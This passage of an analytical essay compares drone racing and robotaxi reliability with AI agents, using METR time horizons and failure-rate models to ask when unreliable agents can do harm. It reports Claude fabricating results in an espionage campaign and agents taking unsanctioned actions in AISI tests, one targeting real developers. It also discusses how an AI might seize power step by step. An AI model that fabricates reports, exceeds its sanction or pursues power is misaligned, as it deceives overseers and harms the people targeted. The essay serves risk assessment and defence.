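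The team then flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds. External cameras recorded its true position, so the team could measure the errors in the drone's own estimates and in the simulator's physics. They added models of both errors to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps. Swift won 15 of its 25 races and beat the best human time by half a second.

Those 50 seconds of real flight made a large difference. Kaufmann and colleagues ran simulated tests with realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics, and three rival methods, including one trained with randomly varied conditions, could not complete a single lap. The rivals improved when they had access to the same data on sensor errors, but only Swift reliably finished the course. Swift is therefore evidence for combining simulation with a little real data rather than for simulation alone.

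Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology relied less on real data. In *MonoRace*, they trained a control network on simulated drones whose physical properties varied randomly, usually by 40% or 50%. The network then controlled real motors without further training. The team still needed real data for the drone's vision, which they trained on 500 labelled photographs and 3,500 artificial images. They also used flight recordings to recalibrate the camera after crashes.

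The Delft drone beat three human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It finished its first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the published results was 19.71 seconds. None of its human opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone did not record one in the final.

The simulator predicted lap times well but predicted crashes poorly. In simulation, every version of the network completed about 90% of its flights. In reality, the version that won the time trial finished five of its seven flights, and the most reliable one finished 88% of its 43 flights. Bahnam and colleagues explain that the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision. Some real crashes also had causes that nobody had planned for, such as an accelerometer that hit its limit in violent turns and camera cables that bent and picked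 up interference.

A racing drone can be a champion even if it crashes often. Swift lost eight of its 25 races through collisions, four with gates and four with the opponent. Each race covered 225 metres, so it had at least one collision for every 700 metres or so of racing. Waymo's cars have one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles. The two rates measure different harms, and a racing drone takes risks on purpose, but they show that success in driving requires far fewer crashes than success in racing.

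| | Drone racing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One known track with marked gates | Streets that can change overnight |
| Score | Finishing time | Safety, progress, legality and comfort |
| Others present | An opponent the drone can mostly ignore | People whose intentions the car must work out |
| Cost of a crash | A damaged drone | Possible injury or death |
| Reliability bar | Win more races than the rival | To match average drivers, no more than one injury crash in about 265,000 miles |
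| A computer's main advantage | Fast reactions and precise control | Constant attention and obedience to rules |

Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, and it could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. The human pilots had a faster camera, could fly on after a crash if the drone still worked, and coped with changes in lighting that could make Swift fail. The Delft drone could not detect other drones, and in a four-drone race it flew into another team's aircraft and came third.

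These results refute the broad claim that systems trained in simulation cannot beat human champions at a physical task. They are weak evidence about driving, because racing is less varied than street driving and does not require going millions of miles without a serious mistake.

### What held driverless cars back

There are at least eight common explanations for the delay. Each would have left different traces if it had been the main cause.

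| Suggested main cause | What we would expect to see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Repaired failures stay repaired, and new kinds replace them | Waymo's cars kept failing at school buses and closed lanes after repairs |
| Other road users | Cars do worst where they must negotiate | Waymo has its largest advantage at junctions |
| Perception | Planners that know every object's position drive well | The best such planner scored below 60 out of 100 in road works |
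| Older learning methods | Old failures disappear once companies adopt newer networks | Service grew faster, but familiar failures continued |
| Limited on-board computing | Robotaxis, which can carry costlier computers than private cars, arrive on time | Robotaxis were late too |
| Proof of safety | Cars released early turn out to be safe | Cruise's cars crashed more often than human Uber drivers |
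| Regulation | Service fills the permitted area soon after a permit | Waymo's California permit covers far more territory than its service |
| Money | Well-funded companies keep their dates | Ford and General Motors missed theirs |

None of these explanations accounts for the whole delay. All of them probably contributed, in proportions that changed over time, and the table shows only whether each was the main cause. Perception was a serious problem in Uber's fatal crash of 2018. Rare events may have been the main cause of delay before companies had large fleets. The need to prove safety probably slowed Waymo, whose cars turned out to be safe, more than it slowed Cruise.

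The explanation that driverless cars took so long because developers began with older methods matters most for predictions about other kinds of AI. In an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised it with Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on driving software from 2017 to 2022. On this view, developers spent much of the decade on basic perception and enough common sense to handle a slightly unfamiliar scene, such as a person waving cars down the road. Today's large language models already have some of that ability, so using them in a new field might be like moving a working robotaxi to another city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

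Karpathy agreed that newer models generalise better, but said they remain fallible and that nobody knows how much of the old work they make unnecessary. The 2026 failures give his doubts some support, because Waymo's cars still drove into closed lanes after the company had moved to fewer, larger networks. But those networks are not general language models, so this is only indirect evidence about Patel's proposal.

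Patel also said that a car's need to react immediately limits the size of its network, while a model that does office work can be much larger and slower. Karpathy roughly agreed, but expected cost and speed to limit office models too once very many people use them.

Karpathy's own explanation is that driverless cars must be extremely reliable. In about 2014 a friend at Google's project took him on a drive around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect. He thought the technology was very close, but public driverless service was still six years away. The work would have been nearly finished if one good drive were enough, as one good game is in chess.

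He calls the work in between a "march of nines". Going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. The number of steps is

nines = log₁₀(failure rate at the start / failure rate at the end)

Suppose a car fails on one ten-mile trip in ten, or once every 100 miles. To match Waymo's rate of one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, it would have to fail 15,000 times less often, an improvement of about 4.2 nines. Karpathy guessed that Tesla improved by two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, 4.2 nines would take about 7 to 10 years, so a car that gave a good demonstration in 2014 would be ready between 2021 and 2024.

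The match with Waymo's history is partly luck, because the calculation mixes two companies and compares ordinary failures with injury crashes. It does show that steady progress toward a high enough standard could take this long without any hidden barrier. However, the assumption that each nine takes the same amount of work is Karpathy's rule of thumb. If road events are heavy-tailed, as Koopman describes, each further nine would take more work than the last, though a growing fleet might reduce the work for later ones by encountering faults sooner.

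Karpathy's account also explains why the other causes mattered so much. A racing drone can tolerate a vision error in one flight out of ten, but developers have to reduce every source of error in a driverless car to a tiny rate before it can carry the public.

### How reliable human drivers are

Alyssa Vance made a similar argument in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022). Researchers usually score AI models by their average performance, while a driver has to avoid the rare disaster. Vance took the American rate of about one death per 100 million miles and assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile:

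100 million miles × 100 decisions = 10 billion decisions per death

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained text-generation models specifically for reliability, and they still failed about three times in 100,000. By this measure, human drivers were about 300,000 times as reliable. Vance expected AI to reach that level eventually, with each extra nine of reliability (going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) typically taking another unit of engineering effort.

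The comparison exaggerates the gap, as several readers pointed out in comments on the essay. Few of a driver's decisions are matters of life and death, and a later decision can correct most mistakes. Suppose a driver errs once in 10,000 decisions and then has three independent chances to notice, each of which catches 99% of errors:

1/10,000 × (1/100)³ = 1 in 10 billion

This driver is no more accurate at each decision than a good AI model, yet causes a death as rarely as Vance's human. The three chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since a driver who is asleep misses all of them, but having several chances still makes a death less likely. Engineers also spent a century designing roads and cars so that human mistakes do less harm, so Vance's number reflects the driver, the car and the road together.

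A driving system uses the same roads as human drivers and also gets chances to correct itself, so it needs to notice when something is going wrong rather than make ten billion flawless decisions in a row.

### From driving to AI in general

Brooks used driving to argue in 2019 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was far off. A machine with those abilities could drive, so AGI cannot come before a car that drives itself:

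date of AGI ≥ date of a car that can drive anywhere

He took the second date from Urmson's forecast of 30 to 50 years. AGI would then take at least that long, and Brooks thought it would take much longer. When 18 people gave dates for AGI in a book of interviews, the average was 2099, and Brooks answered 2200.

The inequality is sound if AGI includes physical skills, but it does not support such a late date. Urmson was describing how long cars would take to spread, which depends on factories, permits and buyers as well as software. He also assumed ordinary progress in AI. If AGI arrived in 2035, it could presumably drive, so a car that can drive anywhere would exist by then. A driving forecast therefore cannot rule out early AGI unless the forecaster already assumed AGI would not come early.

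Other sceptics argue that if AGI were only a few years away, somebody would already have solved driving. This is more persuasive because it starts from a fact rather than a forecast, but it still assumes that driving is one of the earlier human skills machines will acquire. If Moravec's paradox applies, machines may learn to drive only after they can do much of people's desk work.

Christiano admits that he underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and he expects the same gap throughout machine learning. But he thinks it would be wrong to conclude from driving that poor reliability will hold back most uses of AI. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and safety depends on the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can test and reconsider their code before anyone uses it.

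Karpathy disagrees about software. He thinks production code needs its own march of nines because an error in a serious program can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel suggested that a coding agent limited to one mistake every seven years would be very hard to release. He then noted that agents would finish seven years' worth of human work in far less time.

The two positions concern different kinds of error. Tests catch a program that gives the wrong answer, and if they catch 99% of such errors, the programmer can be two nines less reliable. A security hole may pass every test and stay hidden until an attacker finds it. Few driving errors are of the first kind, because nobody can review a swerve before it happens. Whether a job resembles driving therefore depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone can catch it in time. By that standard, drafting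 a report is very unlike driving, and operating a power station's controls is much closer to it.

Physical products also spread more slowly than software. Each extra robotaxi is another car to build, clean and repair, whereas another copy of a software agent needs only computing time. Karpathy accepted this difference when Patel raised it, but he still expects some obstacles to carry over to software agents, including law, insurance and public hostility. He asked what the equivalent would be of people disabling a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it.

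### How much one case can show

A simple calculation shows why a single late technology should change a forecast only modestly. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that reliability will hold back most uses of AI and that it will hold back only a few. If driving had been a typical task, its delay might have been three times as likely in the first case, and the probability of the first case would rise from 50% to 75%. But driving is unusually demanding, so a delay was likely either way. If the chances were 90% and 70%, the update is much smaller:

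0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

These numbers are only illustrative, but the direction of the correction is clear. People also chose driving as an example after it had disappointed them. Anyone who picked Go or drone racing instead would reach the opposite conclusion. The three cases suggest that training in simulation works soonest where the simulator is accurate, failures have minor consequences and success has a clear score. That pattern is more useful for judging a new task than the outcome of any one case, although three cases are few and other differences between them could explain it.

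Christiano's own update was small. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, defining it as AI with the economic impact of cheap simulated human experts. That was close to his hindsight figure for the ten-city bet, but he thought it an important difference that people who worked on driverless cars had considered such a figure too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected considered it too low for their own technology.

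### The arguments after the growth of 2025 and 2026

Brooks, Vance, Christiano and Karpathy made their statements between 2019 and October 2025, before the largest expansion of robotaxi service. The statements therefore can't show whether the expansion changed anyone's mind, but the expansion is a test of what each of them said.

Karpathy had already seen some of the growth. In June 2025 he warned people not to regard driving as solved, according to Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025). By October he thought the technology had "crossed a threshold where it kind of feels real", but he still considered it far from finished. His test is whether people still need a driving licence, and little changed on that measure in 2026.

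Two of his supporting reasons now look weaker. He said that Waymo had very few cars, but its driverless fleet has since grown to about 4,500. He also suspected that companies still used human drivers who were out of sight, though he admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo. Waymo has since disclosed that it has far too few remote workers for each car to have a hidden driver. His other reason, that the service was not yet economical, may still hold, because a growing fleet can lose money.

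Brooks doubted in 2019 that driverless cars would be on the roads in the next few years. Seventeen months later, a service that met the three conditions he had set opened in part of Phoenix. He also expected cities to change their roads to suit the cars, but Waymo reached 15 cities on ordinary streets. His larger claim, about cars that can drive anywhere, still holds. The freeway ban showed that he was also right to tell a reader that good average performance does not include edge cases.

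The growth matters most for Vance's argument, because it supplies the miles to test it. Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. At 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal crash per 13.6 billion decisions, approximately. Human drivers are in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 4.5 billion decisions or so. Two crashes are too few to prove that Waymo is better, and its cars had human help and drove on streets Waymo had chosen. Still, on the roads where it operates, the best driving system no longer trails human drivers by the five orders of magnitude that Vance estimated in 2022.

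## Whether a harmful AI agent needs a driver's reliability

Waymo lost access to California's freeways after its cars entered closed lanes, although nobody was injured in the autumn incidents. The public judges a driver by its worst moments, the operator is held responsible for them, and a regulator can withdraw permission to drive. Someone who uses AI to do harm may face none of these pressures.

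An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps by itself. A criminal who uses one can try many times, may lose little when it fails and does not seek regulatory approval. The same could be true of an agent that pursued a harmful goal of its own. If so, a failure rate that would keep a car off the road would not necessarily stop an agent from doing serious damage, and the long wait for robotaxis is weak evidence about when such damage could begin.

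The claim about permits is partly true. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor customers and close their accounts. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run privately. According to The Decoder, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open models performed as well in cyberattack tests as closed models had four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps by closed ones.

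### Many attempts and long plans

If each attempt has the same independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 60, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. RAND's calculation for test fleets uses the same formula, with a death as the rare event. A robotaxi that failed on 5% of its trips would also have a 95% chance of at least one failure in 60 trips, and nobody would license it. But an attacker that fails on most attempts can still succeed by trying repeatedly.

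It also means that defenders, rather than the agent, have to be reliable. To keep the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts below 5%, defenders could miss no more than about one attempt in 1,170.

Long plans have the opposite effect. If a plan has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the plan works 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the time. The next table combines the two calculations, assuming that all steps and attempts are independent.

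| Steps in the plan, at 95% each | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 60 succeeds | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 50 | 8% | 99% | 38 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 30% | About 500 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 0.2% | About 85,000 |

An attacker with 60 tries can therefore expect to complete a 50-step plan but not a 200-step one. Noticing mistakes helps more than restarting the whole plan. If the agent can detect a failed step and retry it once, with the second try independent of the first, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the 50-step plan works 88% of the time.

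### Ord's constant-hazard model

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that agents can handle by timing skilled people on software tasks, then running agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent should have a 50% chance of completing.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a human. This is how radioactive atoms decay, and it gives each agent a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, T₅₀:

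chance of completing a task of length t = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour ones. The model would fit tasks that consist of many subtasks in a row, where failing at any one of them ruins the whole. For a required success rate q, the longest suitable task is

T_q / T₅₀ = ln(q) / ln(0.5)

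The length of task an agent can complete with 80% reliability is about a third of its 50% horizon, and with 99% reliability it is about 1/69. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the length by roughly ten.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, an employer who needs 99% reliability can give it tasks that take a person up to 52 seconds. An attacker with 60 independent tries needs only a 4.9% chance of success on each to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. By the same formula, the agent has a 4.9% chance on tasks that take a person about 4.4 hours, 300 times as long as the employer's tasks.

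The employer's wait may also be shorter than it first appeared. When METR's horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. AISI has since found from METR's data that 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, the delay would be just over two years.

### What the measured horizons show

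METR's results at 80% reliability are a check on the model.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, constant-hazard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |

Both agents run on models from the AI company Anthropic. Ord considered the first result close enough to his prediction, given the noise in the data. The second result is much further from his prediction. METR released it in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% ones, whereas Ord's model implies about three times. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at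 95%, so every figure for 99% comes from a curve rather than a test.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, with a second parameter k that allows the failure rate to change during a task. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which means a falling one. On this curve

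T₉₉ / T₅₀ = (1/69)^(1/k) ≈ 1/1,160

The agent with a one-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three seconds, but its chance of completing a 4.4-hour task would rise from 5% to 19%. The asymmetry between employer and attacker would be even larger. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord now calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

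Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that Ord's second conclusion doesn't follow from such curves either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce what looks like a falling failure rate. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes, with a constant failure rate within each kind. The agent fails 25% of ten-minute tasks. If the tasks are lengthened to 20 minutes, it fails only 17% of those it would have completed at 10 minutes, because most of those are the easy kind.

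Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For five leading AI models in METR's older data, the rates appeared to rise, though this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with that data. If the rates do rise, a very long plan could be harder to complete than either of Ord's models predicts.

The latest horizons are also imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% standard "does not address reliable performance". That is a good objection to replacing a driver or an accountant with such an agent, but a much weaker one to a warning about misuse, because someone with 60 tries doesn't need a success rate anywhere near 50%.

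A stronger objection is that the tests overstate the agents' abilities. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Real attacks, like real work, are likely to be messy.

### Are repeated attempts independent?

METR ran most agents several times on each task, which allows a direct test of the assumption behind 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated that about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures if every run were independent and its chance of success depended only on the agent and the length of the task. The actual figure was 83%.

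An agent that averages 50% on tasks of a certain length may therefore solve some of them nearly every time and others almost never. Retrying the tasks it almost never solves achieves little. How this affects an attacker depends on whether the attempts are all on the same target. Suppose the average success rate is 5% in two worlds. In one, 5% of attempts on each target succeed, while in the other, every attempt succeeds on 5% of targets and every attempt fails on the rest.

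| | Every target falls 5% of the time | 5% of targets always fall |
|---|---|---|
| 60 attempts on one target | 95% chance of a success | 5% |
| One attempt on each of 60 targets | 95% | 95% |

METR's data resemble a mixture of the two. They weaken the argument that a persistent attacker will defeat a particular well-protected target, but not the argument that an attacker who will accept any target will find a weak one.

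Runs might also fail together because they took place at the same time, for example during a fault in the testing system. Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches and found no clear sign that those from the same batch agreed more often, though the test had little power to detect a modest effect. On this evidence, differences between tasks are more likely than shared timing to explain most of the unanimity.

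### An espionage campaign and a simulated attack

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its Claude model to target roughly 30 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a "handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to five, the attackers succeeded against 10% to 17% of their targets. No robotaxi company could survive with that success rate, but a few successes may justify a whole espionage campaign. If each attack independently has a 10% chance of success, 30 attacks have a 96% chance of producing at least one success.

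The attackers still had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes fabricated results. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Human help made up for the system's unreliability, much as remote assistance does for a robotaxi. The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, in which it could see only how Claude was used.

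AISI has tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

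If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of runs would require 96.3% reliability at each step, and finishing 60% would require 98.4%, so a small improvement per step could have doubled the completion rate. But with only ten runs of each version, the 95% intervals are 7–65% for the first and 26–88% for the second, so some or all of the difference could be luck.

The independent-steps model also predicts that the first version would complete about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. This hints that the difficult steps came late, though there were very few runs.

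These exercises were easier than attacks on a well-protected company. The attacker started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. AISI says it cannot tell from the results whether the model could attack well-defended systems. But on shorter, self-contained security tasks, a model's unreliability offers less and less protection. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

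According to the research group Epoch AI, some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release brought no catastrophe. This counts against the idea that a capable model quickly leads to disaster once people can use it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary computer break-ins, which victims may not notice or report.

### When more attempts stop helping

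One shared obstacle can defeat every attempt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common defence, such as a software update installed on every target, blocks the attack completely. If it does not, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is 50%, instead of the 95% it would be if the attempts were independent. Even a million attempts would not raise it above 50%. Shared software can also help the attacker, since a method that works on one target may work on thousands.

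Failures can alert defenders as well. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, because somebody notices and shuts it down. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, then

chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Eventual success if p = 5% | p needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Any above zero |
| 1% | 84% | 1% |
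| 10% | 34% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 100% | 5% | 50% |

AISI's simulated network corresponds to the first row. In the espionage campaign, the sustained activity eventually led to detection. Anthropic then closed accounts and notified affected organisations, but several intrusions had already succeeded. Detection also ends one campaign, but the group behind it may continue.

The argument that attackers can tolerate failure therefore depends on d. When d is close to zero, a poor agent is good enough. As d rises, the attacker becomes more like a robotaxi operator, which may lose its permit after a few bad failures. Defenders can raise d by detecting failed attempts and sharing what they learn, even if they cannot make the agents less capable.

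Current tests reveal little about how agents perform when failure has serious consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Very few of them penalize mistakes, and none involves competing with another agent. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no guide to whether AI will soon pose severe risks. This conclusion is too strong for harms that an agent can attempt many times, losing little with each failure, because the tests resemble those conditions fairly well. The criticism applies much better to using the horizons to forecast harms that allow only one attempt.

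### Which harms tolerate failure

| Harm | Attempts available | Cost of a failure | Is a low success rate enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and indiscriminate intrusion | Thousands | Usually small | Yes |
| A single large attack, such as cutting off a region's power | Few | Exposure, arrest, stronger defences | Only if most steps can be repeated unnoticed |
| Seizing lasting power over a country or the world | Perhaps one | Shutdown, or a united response | Probably not |

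Fraud fits the argument best. A swindler who approaches 10,000 people and deceives 0.1% of them has ten victims, and the other 9,990 may ignore the message. One person's refusal rarely protects the next, though d is not zero even here, because banks and email providers respond to patterns of failed attempts.

In a single large attack, how reliable the agent must be depends on the stage. Attackers can repeat the planning in private and discard the agent's mistakes, as the people behind the espionage campaign did when their agent fabricated results, but they cannot repeat the final act unnoticed. The agent can still be unreliable if skilled people supervise it and catch its errors in time, though needing those people removes some of the advantage of using an agent.

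The argument is weakest for an attempt to seize lasting power, whether by an AI system or by people using one. Such an attempt would probably require many steps, and opponents would try to stop it. If each step had a 95% chance of success, a 50-step plan that allowed no second attempt would fail 92% of the time. Rehearsing the plan in a simulator would leave a severe sim-to-real gap, because there are no recordings of how governments, companies and armies would respond to such an attempt by an AI system.

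However, an 8% chance that a harmful agent succeeds is still too high for everyone else, just as passengers would not accept an 8% chance of a fatal crash. More than one group or system might also try. If 20 of them each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. The true figure should be lower, because the first failure would probably make later attempts harder.

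An AI agent could also take power through a series of small gains rather than one decisive move. If each step were easy to excuse or reverse when it went wrong, the agent could fail at some and keep going, much as a fraudster can. A cautious agent might instead wait until its chances were better, in which case low reliability would only delay the attempt. Researchers can count attempts and successes for intrusion, but they have no comparable evidence for either of these possibilities.

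### Harm by accident

An unreliable agent can also do harm that nobody intended. AISI ran seven models through 122 simulated cyberattacks between 25 and 28 July 2026. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the most serious case reported, a version of Mythos 5 without its safety filters targeted real software developers. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but had them work alone over many steps towards goals such as finding a protected piece of data.

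The comparison with driving holds for accidents of this kind, because the operator wants no harm done and has to answer for any that occurs, and every additional run adds another chance of an accident. About 8% of these runs included an unsanctioned action. At that rate, an organisation that carried out 60 similar runs would be almost certain to have at least one. The rate does not apply to office work, since the agents had instructions to attack a simulated network.

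An agent that makes fewer mistakes therefore causes fewer accidents for a careful owner, but it does more harm for a malicious one because it completes longer plans.
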